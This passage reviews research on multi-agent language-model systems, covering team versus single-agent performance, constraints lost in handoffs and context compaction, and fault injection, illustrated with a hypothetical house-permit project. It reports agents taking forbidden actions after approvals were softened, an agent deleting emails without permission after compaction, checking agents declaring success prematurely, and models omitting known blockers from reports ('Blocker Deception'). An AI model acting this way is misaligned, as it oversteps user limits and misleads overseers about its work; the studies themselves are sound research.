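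The traces suggest why teams did better than single agents in finance but worse in Minecraft. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for thinking. In the financial tasks, separate agents could read regulatory news, company filings and reports on operations at the same time. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less.

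The financial and Minecraft tasks differed in how much each step depended on the one before. They were almost equally complex, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 on Kim and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, so difficulty alone does not explain the contrast in results.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. Their statistical model estimates the benefit of adding agents as roughly proportional to

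0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

where *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at *b* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents tend to do harm. The rule matched the results for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

The true threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. There are also exceptions on both sides. Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent at office work, although the single agent already scored 63%. A central scheduler did worse than a single agent at command-line work, although the single agent scored only 34%.

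Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their own checks support it only partly. The effect of the single agent's success rate on overall success survived the strictest check, but it shows mainly that easy tasks are easier for all agents, whether alone or in teams. The claim about falling returns depends on a different term, which multiplies that rate by the number of agents. This effect weakened to a suggestive pattern after a correction for testing many effects at once. Falling returns are still plausible, since a team cannot add much to an agent that rarely fails. The 45% figure is best read as a rule of thumb for models of 2025.

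Coordination also adds turns quickly as teams grow. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralised team about 28. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns, which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, each agent in a large team would have very little left for its own reasoning.

If a team has to mix strong and weak models, it seems better to use the strong ones as workers. In web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak scheduler did better than those with a strong scheduler and weak workers in all three model families.

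### What the amplification figures mean

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a central scheduler. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the execution traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how much more often agents fail at tasks. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%. For final failures, Kim and colleagues put the ratio at between 1.1 and 1.3.

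Trace-level amplification had no clear effect of its own on success once the statistical model accounted for other measures of coordination. This is weak evidence either way, because Kim and colleagues used a single figure for each kind of team across all six benchmarks.

A central scheduler did reduce some errors. Agents under one ignored something already established, such as a fact or constraint, at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. This kind of mistake put the two-storey house too close to its boundary, so a scheduler that rereads earlier results would be useful. Adding more communication channels increased coordination failures, such as misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents out of step with one another. These occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% under a central scheduler alone.

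The statistical model explained 37% of the variance in success on configurations it had not seen, or 41% with a measure of AI model ability based on the benchmarks themselves. A much simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 36%. The full version was better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations. But it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the data entirely, and house design would also be new to it.

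### Spending more or working together

Anthropic's research system showed a much larger gain. In an internal test in 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

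Anthropic's teams also used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. A single agent used about 4 times as many as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore measures the combined effect of using a team and using more tokens.

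In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team. They gave the single agent and each team the same total limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. The models were Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all from 2025.

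| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team had room for useful reasoning. At every larger limit, the single agent performed best or was statistically tied for best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full text available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that a team makes from that text. Then

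I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from a text cannot reveal more about the answer than the text itself. An agent with the full text could always write the same messages and then decide exactly as the next agent would have done, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

Real models use their text imperfectly, so Tran and Kiela tested how a single agent compares with agents working in sequence when the text is harder to use. When they replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential agents were clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the sequential agents ahead. Splitting the work seems to help more when the text is badly corrupted than when it is merely long or cluttered.

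In their analysis of 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the team were both wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but more often the team drifted from the question. In 23 cases, the team's notes contained the right answer but its final reply did not.

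### Is an equal budget a fair test?

Giving a team and a single agent the same budget arguably removes the team's main advantage, which is that it can use more tokens at once and hold more text than fits in one context window. Five workers with windows of 200,000 tokens can read up to a million tokens between them and send the lead agent a few pages each. The theorem does not rule out a benefit from this, because it compares a full text with messages made from that same text. If the workers read documents that the single agent never opens, the team has more information to work with.

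For a house, the extra cost of a team hardly matters. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent work. If a single agent read 2 million tokens and wrote 200,000 while preparing the permit application, it would cost $24 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A team that used ten times as much would cost $240, or about 0.1% of the budget for the house, which an owner would gladly pay to avoid a refused permit.

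But a single agent can also use a larger budget to read more sources, work for longer or check its results again. A comparison with unequal budgets therefore cannot show whether the team or the larger budget made the difference. Tran and Kiela's results suggest that extra thinking soon stops helping on questions that fit in one context window. Their single agent gained less than one point between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the debating agents caught up without overtaking it. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, however, the team performed 80.8% better than a single agent on the same budget. The results most likely differ because the financial tasks had separate sources to search with tools, while Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools and worked from text alone.

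The objection therefore holds for research that exceeds one context window, but is much weaker for reasoning over a text that fits. It is also unclear how these results carry over to current models. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that agents were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time, whereas its page for Fable 5.2 describes the model coordinating hundreds of worker agents, sometimes more than a thousand, over several days. Better delegation would make teams more useful, but improvements in single agents would leave less for a team to add.

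### One prompt instead of a scheduler

A chain can also perform poorly because its scheduler shows the model too little at a time. Dennis and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with three customer-service procedures: booking a trip (14 steps), solving problems with the video software Zoom (14 steps), and processing an insurance claim (55 steps). In one condition, a scheduler built with LangGraph, a widely used toolkit, gave the model the instructions for the current step and made an extra model call at each branch to choose the next step. In the other, the model received the whole procedure at the start and kept track of its own progress. Both conditions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, and each handled 200 simulated customers per procedure.

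| Procedure | Failures with a scheduler | Failures with everything in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24% | 11.5% |
| Zoom support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

With the scheduler, some travel conversations ended too early or kept repeating themselves. In the insurance procedure, a mistake at the start could lead to the wrong questions, then a wrong decision about coverage and an unresolved claim. The single prompt needed fewer model calls but cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because every call included the whole procedure.

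Another Claude model judged the conversations, and it may have preferred the freer style of the unscheduled agent, which worked from a single prompt. When Dennis and colleagues repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that agent largely lost its advantage in how natural the conversations sounded, but it still scored higher for completing the task, using the customer's information accurately and staying consistent.

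The experiment tested scheduling, not teamwork, since a single model did the talking in both conditions. Its results also don't count against ordinary code. LangGraph chose branches based on a model's reading of the conversation, which could be wrong, while a program that compares an estimate of $267,200 with a limit of $250,000 will always choose the right branch. Dennis and colleagues accept that schedulers may still help with database and file work, with combining different models, and with weaker models that need more guidance. Their longest procedure was only about 4,000 tokens, so the model could easily read all of it on every turn.

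### Dividing up the house

Looking up rules and records is the part of the house project that best suits a team. One agent could read the zoning code, another the land records and a third the utility maps, and each could return a short summary. Like the searches in the financial tasks, these lookups involve a lot of text and depend little on one another. Finding current prices for timber, windows and roofing is similar. The summaries may leave out a condition that matters later, so the scheduler should have access to the original text.

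The design is more like the Minecraft tasks. The number of storeys determines the side yards, the side yards limit the width, and the width affects the beams and the cost. Anthropic advises keeping such closely connected work in one agent, and dividing a job by the information each part needs rather than by profession. In one of its experiments, a team of a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

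The invented chain made this mistake, because its design agent had neither the cost formula nor the complete side-yard rule. The formula fits on one line, so the agent could have used it as a tool and rejected its first plan before passing that plan on. The full rule would have kept the agent from drawing a two-storey house 36 feet wide. If the first design had been sound, the five tasks would have taken five agent runs instead of twelve.

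A separate agent is also useful for checking the finished design. It needs the drawings and the rules but not the design's history, so little information can be lost in the handoff. It should work from the zoning code itself instead of the zoning agent's message. Anthropic warns that checking agents often run one or two tests and then declare success, and recommends listing every test they must complete. For the house, those tests would cover the side yards, the height, the share of the lot covered, and whether the drawings match the estimate.

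The permit application follows a known procedure, so if the town's instructions are only a few thousand tokens long, Dennis and colleagues' results support giving all of them to one agent. The check for the owner's approval before filing should remain in ordinary code, since even the agent with the full procedure failed on one insurance claim in twenty.

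## What is lost when agents hand over work in words

In the invented house, the zoning agent wrote in its handoff that 5-foot side yards were allowed only for one-storey houses, but the illegal two-storey redesign still went ahead. Other handoffs fail because the summary leaves out a rule, or because the agent writing it has not yet understood what it has seen. Several experiments from 2026 test these failures, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

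### A condition that no longer stops anything

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a condition after an agent correctly identifies it. They invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company, in which a required approval was missing. A reviewer with access to the full policy identified the missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor that could not see the policy read the handoff and chose an action from a list. All 1,296 episodes in the main test began with a correct review, so any later error came from the handoff or the executor's response to it.

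In one example, the reviewer found that a vendor summary needed security approval before anyone could send it. The handoff described the approval as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish between mentioning a condition and keeping it binding. A handoff mentions a condition if the next agent can still find it in the text. It keeps the condition binding only if the condition still limits what that agent may do. They describe a binding condition with four fields:

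- **Stop status:** whether the action is forbidden for now
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen first
- **Responsible authority:** who can resolve the matter
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do in the meantime

A constraint counted as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out information the next agent needed to act on it. The table shows how often this happened with different kinds of handoff, and how often the executor then chose a forbidden action.

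| Handoff | Constraints weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the full condition directly | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compresses the text repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compresses it but keeps the format of the record | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fits the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
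| Cites a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated compression weakened nearly every constraint, but it led to only about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to a later agent. How well a handoff preserves constraints is thus a poor predictor of how often the next agent will do something forbidden. This may be because compression mostly deletes information, whereas deferral gives the executor a reason to go ahead by making it seem that someone else has already dealt with the matter.

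The wording of the handoff also matters. In a separate test of compression, a light summary weakened 25% of constraints and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions 54% of the time. With the two heaviest kinds of compression, which also stressed that everyone agreed on delivering the work, the rate was about 80%. The versions differed in length, format and tone at once, so the test can't show which of these differences caused the increase.

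The repeated compression was also partly simulated, because a single model response contained the whole series of handoffs, where a real chain would have used several agents. Sun and colleagues repeated some of the conditions with separate agents in AutoGen and LangGraph, but ran only eight episodes per condition. When the handoff left the approval to a later agent, the executor chose the forbidden action in six of eight AutoGen episodes and five of eight LangGraph episodes.

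Some models chose forbidden actions much more often than others. Across all conditions in the main test, DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning chose one 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini never did. Extended reasoning did not reliably prevent these choices. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4 never chose a forbidden action without extended reasoning but did so 17.6% of the time with it. All of these models are older than the current leading ones, so the percentages are of little use for estimating how often a chain would fail today.

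### Repairing the handoff

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executor set-ups. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. After the researchers inserted all four fields, the executors never chose a forbidden action, and the share of runs in which they recognised the condition as blocking rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because an executor that followed its instructions would stop almost by design. It was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a fallback if the handoff contained an explicit block, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. The repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe one.

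A more informative test compared single fields. A model wrote new handoffs from the same source material, and the researchers added one field at a time.

| Field added to the handoff | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Telling the executor which approval was missing hardly changed what it did, while telling it plainly that the action was blocked prevented every forbidden action. The other fields are still useful, because an agent told only to stop has no way to resume the work.

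The researchers also left the damaged handoffs as they were and told the executor to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. This safeguard is easy to add, and the result suggests that the high rates depend partly on the executor acting on what it reads without checking it. But the instruction protects only the agent that receives it, and any other agent that reads the same handoff still gets the weakened version.

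### The soil report, written twice

Suppose the structural agent in the house example sizes the foundation for firm ground and adds a condition: no filing before the soil report. The scheduler gathers the results and writes to the permit agent:

> The two-storey design (32 by 18 ft) has passed zoning and the structural check, and the estimate of $246,860 is within budget. The foundation assumes firm ground. A soil report is still to come and should go in the file when it arrives. Please complete the forms and drawings so we can file as soon as the owner approves.

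Nothing in this message is false, and it mentions the soil report. But it describes the report as an attachment that can follow later, and lists the owner's approval as the only remaining condition for filing. An owner who saw only this summary would have little reason to withhold approval.

With the four fields, the same condition looks like this:

> No agent may submit the permit application for design version 3 until a soil report for this lot confirms that the ground can carry the foundation as drawn. The owner's soil engineer is responsible for the report, and no agent may waive it. Meanwhile, the agent should complete the forms and drawings, ask the owner to order the soil test, and keep the application as a draft.

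The permit agent can still do nearly all its work and can identify what to request. Ordinary software can also read the first line, so the filing tool could reject any application whose status is "blocked". That protection can fail if any agent can rewrite the record, because an agent summarizing it later could change "blocked" to "pending" as easily as the first message turned a condition into an attachment.

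As with zoning, the design version matters because a soil report that justifies a foundation for version 3 may not justify one for a heavier version 4. A new design should therefore reset the status to "blocked".

### Rules that disappear from an agent's own summary

An agent working alone can also lose the soil condition when its context window fills up and it has to summarise the contents. This summarising, which developers call compaction, amounts to a handoff from the agent to itself.

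In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in all 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a short message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

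The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which again shows that an agent can break a rule that is in its context.

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Two simple methods that do not use a language model to write the summary kept none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. In the tool-use sessions, the summaries kept about 90% of instructions when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000.

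The most effective remedy was a separate program that extracted the user's constraints, stored them on their own and attached them to every new summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings. Asking the model to pay special attention to constraints while summarising also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in long chats.

Compaction can remove rules without making the work visibly worse. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on jobs that ran for hours. In one job, an agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it could not copy the original, it could not use the internet, and the new program had to be its own work. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Yet compacting more often did not measurably change the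 scores of the two models with the largest context windows.

Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. An agent can open its files to see what it has built so far, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Similarly, in real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

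The house project could lose a condition in the same way. The house's width, floor area and beam sizes are in the building information model, where any agent can look them up, but the instruction "No filing before the soil report" might exist in only one message. The drawings could be excellent and the estimate correct even if that condition were lost.

### Knowledge that no single agent has yet

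In these experiments, someone had already stated the rule that was lost. But agents also discover things as they work, and a discovery can take several runs. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to measure how much of this knowledge survives a handoff.

In one world, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move in between. The agent has to learn all this by trial and error. It plays a "life" of limited length and scores up to five marks for progress towards the goal. Each new life starts from a different layout, so the agent can reuse a rule it has learned but not a memorised list of moves.

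Liu first made sure that the rules could fit in a short note. For every world, the designer stated them in at most 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. With that note, the weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. So when an agent fails after receiving a 300-character note from another agent, the note was usually poor.

The main comparison was between one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything, and a chain of eight agents that each played one life and passed on a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent reached the goal in 74% of the later lives and the chain in 57%. For four of the models, the chain ended up doing about as well as a single agent had after four lives, and for the other two it did slightly worse.

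The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: a new agent takes over each time, the record of the past has to fit in 300 characters, and every note after the first builds on an earlier one. Liu added two intermediate arrangements to separate these effects. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where it lost the most.

| Who plays | What a new player receives | What the writer of a note can read | Marks out of 5 |
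|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | No notes | 4.24 |
| Eight agents | Full record of earlier lives | No notes | 4.29 |
| Eight agents | A 300-character note | Full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Eight agents | A 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the total loss of 2.59 marks splits into three parts:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

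Changing the agent did not lower the score, but compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 marks. Writing notes from notes lowered it by a further 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss. A chain recovers this part of the loss when the writer of each note can read the full record, even if the notes are no longer than before. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, recovered only 40%, because it was also worse at summarising the full record.

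Liu attributes the loss to short notes, which contain mostly conclusions. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the first few agents see only fragments of it and leave them out because they don't know which ones matter. The next agent then cannot combine them with its own. The contents of the notes support this explanation. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

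Giving the writer better instructions did not help. When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the chain scored 1.57, compared with 1.65 for a plain note. Longer notes raised the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

The 70% and 82% come from the worlds with the largest measured losses. In some of these the chain was merely unlucky, so the figures exaggerate how much the full record helps. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 marks, or 61%. The worlds are also tiny games, and 300 characters is less than a tenth as long as the summaries Anthropic's worker agents return. The size of the loss probably won't carry over to professional work, but the advice to write each summary from the original record takes little effort to follow.

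Suppose a chain of agents is planning a house. The structural agent's foundation design assumes firm ground, and the cost agent's estimate is only $3,140 under the limit. An agent with both facts can work out that bad soil would probably push the house over budget, and that the owner should order the soil test before paying for anything else. But if the scheduler writes each summary from the previous one, it may have dropped the remark about firm ground by the time the estimate arrives.

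### Obstacles missing from the report

A final report to the user is also a handoff, and agents sometimes leave out problems they know about. OpenAI found this when it tested two new models in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". Its overview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

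In the house example, a structural agent might fail to open the county's soil map, assume firm ground and report that the foundation is adequate. The scheduler would then have no reason to order a soil report. This is worse than a caveat because even a careful reader could not find the problem in the message.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, whereas Liu found that instructions hardly help. The difference is probably that OpenAI's models had encountered the obstacle and only had to mention it, while Liu's agents had not yet worked out the rule they were supposed to pass on. An instruction to list every failed tool call would therefore be useful in the house chain. Telling agents to pass on everything important would help less, because they don't always know what will turn out to be important.

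### When to use fields and when to use prose

Fields are best for conditions that an agent has already recognised. A blank field is easier to notice than a sentence missing from a paragraph. Software can check a field before it allows an action, and can copy it from one handoff to the next without having a model rephrase it. The experiments support this use, as compression that kept the record's format weakened far fewer constraints than ordinary repeated compression, and storing a user's instructions separately saved most of them.

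The advantage mostly disappears for half-finished work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), KC and Budathoki stopped a coding agent partway through a task and had another take over. They created 181 such handoffs from 75 programming tasks. The second agent received the files alone, with the full trace, with notes in free prose, or with notes under fixed headings. The table shows the results when the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did both halves of the work.

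| What the second agent received | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full trace | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and prose notes | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

Any explanation of the earlier work saved the second agent a lot of effort, mainly because it did not have to repeat tests or guess why a file had changed. The effect on the number of solved tasks was smaller, and for the notes it was not statistically significant with this model. Prose and structured notes performed almost equally well. Both clearly raised the success rate of another model, Devstral, from 34.3% to 43.6% with prose and 44.8% with structured notes. The full trace raised it to 49.2%.

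Unlike Sun's executor, these agents had instructions to treat the handoff as historical evidence and check the files before relying on it. That may be one reason the format mattered so little, since an agent that inspects the work can fill some of the gaps in a note. However, inspecting the drawings will not reveal a missing approval.

Free language is also better for information that the form's designer did not expect. Suppose the land records include a remark that the neighbour's builders hit water at four feet. The remark isn't a soil report and doesn't forbid anything, so it has no obvious place in the four fields, but a design agent that reads it might still avoid a basement. Liu's ledger shows that too much structure can lower scores. At 600 characters it scored 1.95, while a plain note of the same length scored 2.48.

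The house chain could combine the two forms by keeping binding conditions in fields that pass unchanged from agent to agent and using prose for reasons, doubts and odd observations. It could also let every agent open the original record. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the median opening prompt with a full trace was about 87,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 tokens, a tenth of a 200,000-token window. With Qwen, the second agent still used about half as many tokens overall, because it had less to rediscover.

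The form's fields can pass on a judgement only if an agent has made it. In every episode of Sun and colleagues' test, the reviewer had already correctly found the missing approval. If the structural agent never notices that its foundation depends on the soil, it will enter "clear" as the stop status, and the form will look complete.

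## What failed runs and deliberately injected faults show

Researchers have two ways to find errors that no agent noticed. They read the traces of failed runs and classify what went wrong, or they plant a known fault in a run and watch what happens, a method called fault injection.

Suppose an engineer reads the traces of 100 failed house projects and finds that the cost agent priced an outdated drawing in 30 of them. Outdated drawings are then common among the failures, but they may be just as common among the successes. If the engineer instead gives the cost agent an outdated drawing in 100 new runs, and 80 of them fail compared with 10 of 100 ordinary runs, the drawing clearly causes failures. But this experiment can't show how often the cost agent would get an outdated drawing in normal work. Deciding which fault to fix first takes both numbers:

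runs lost to a fault = how often it occurs × (failure rate with it − failure rate without it)

A lost message that raises the failure rate by 80 percentage points but occurs once in 1,000 runs causes 0.08% of runs to fail. A misread rule that raises the failure rate by only 20 points but occurs in one run in ten causes 2% to fail, or 25 times as many.

### Counting failures in traces

Many studies classify failures with MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. The researchers collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and defined 14 types of failure in three groups.

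| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, disobeying the task description, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, give the agreement between MAST's human annotators as κ = 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

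κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree half the time by guessing, a κ of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. That is high, but a language model labelled most of the traces, so the shares also depend on its accuracy. Some failures also fit several types. In the example of the illegal two-storey house, the design agent ignored the condition in the zoning agent's message, and the scheduler failed to repeat the zoning check. An annotator could count the failure as misalignment, poor verification or both.

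The Berkeley researchers also tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role instructions raised its success on a set of programming tasks from 25% to about 34%, and a redesigned workflow raised it to about 41%. They concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions. They used older models such as GPT-4o, so the percentages may be quite different for current agents.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. The table shows how often two types of failure appeared.

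| Failure type and model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification, Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Incorrect verification, Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| Incorrect verification, GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |
| Repeated steps, Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 59% |

Repeated steps were common in failed runs but nearly as common in successful ones, so an engineer who counted them only in failed runs would probably give them too much weight. Incorrect verification distinguishes failed runs from successful ones much better. This is partly true by definition, because a checker can approve a wrong answer only if the run produces one.

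MAST's traces come from systems whose agents share a scheduler and a workspace. On a building project, the owner's agents might deal with a contractor's agents, which work for someone else and keep their own records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for such cases. Some of MAST's types, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent has its own context. Others change meaning, because an act that is loyal to one party can be a failure for another. A contractor's agent that keeps its lowest acceptable price secret is doing its job, even if the owner's cost agent then produces a poor estimate.

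### Planting a fault and following it

Chen and colleagues injected five of MAST's failure types into a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous step's result. They chose arithmetic because a program can check the final answer exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the steps, with 30 runs for each fault. To see whether the results depended on the task being abstract, they then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

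| Planted fault | Correct final answer, arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| False information in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting results from agents | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic version, the agent noticed and did the sum by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation about a third of the time. The agent never recovered from the last three faults, which raised no error message. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, recovered from conflicting results in only 10% of runs and never recovered from the other two faults. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still there on the second attempt.

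Chen and colleagues also measured how many later stages a fault corrupted. For the four faults other than the failed tool call, the average rose from 0.93 stages in a three-stage chain to 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. In the seven-stage chain, three of these faults corrupted all five stages they could reach, and ambiguous instructions corrupted 3.7 on average. Much of the increase follows from the design of the test, and Chen and colleagues accept that a chain of sums partly guarantees it. In the house project, an error spreads only to tasks that use the wrong figure. A wrong width would affect the beams, the cost and the forms, but not the soil test.

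*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of 15 faults. Some were planted by changing the instructions, such as telling an agent to accept everything another agent says as absolute truth. Others were planted by rewriting an agent's output, such as replacing "likely" with a definite statement, or by sending messages to the wrong place. In systems whose agents could revise earlier work, more than 40% of the faults that made a straight-line workflow fail did no lasting damage.

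Jia and colleagues found that stronger models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed instructions so strictly. A capable structural agent told to trust the design agent completely might approve a beam it would otherwise have questioned.

### When messages go missing

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged messages between agents in 100 tasks from five fields, without changing the agents themselves. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Another 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had visibly disturbed the work.

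Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the share was 76.2%. A cost agent that gets no drawing will probably stop or ask for one, but if the drawing lacks the upper floor, the agent may price the house without that floor.

Faults did less damage when the information could reach its destination another way. Zhou and colleagues compared agents arranged in a sequence, a hierarchy, and a flat layout. With faults injected, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequence and 3.2% for the hierarchy. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the last step, when an agent hands its evidence to the one that checks or decides. In the flat layout, the receiving agent could often still get the evidence by another path.

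In a matched comparison, switching to the flat layout fixed between 19% and 27% of the failures. Switching to a different model fixed at most 4.5%, which makes sense because even an excellent model cannot read a message it never received.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* seems to contradict this, because the performance of its hierarchical teams fell least, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But the researchers there made some agents give wrong answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues interfered with delivery. A hierarchy probably helps when a second agent can see a wrong answer and challenge it, and hurts when the only copy of a result has to pass through one agent. This is another reason to let every agent in the house chain open the original record, not only the scheduler's summary.

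### Finding the step to blame

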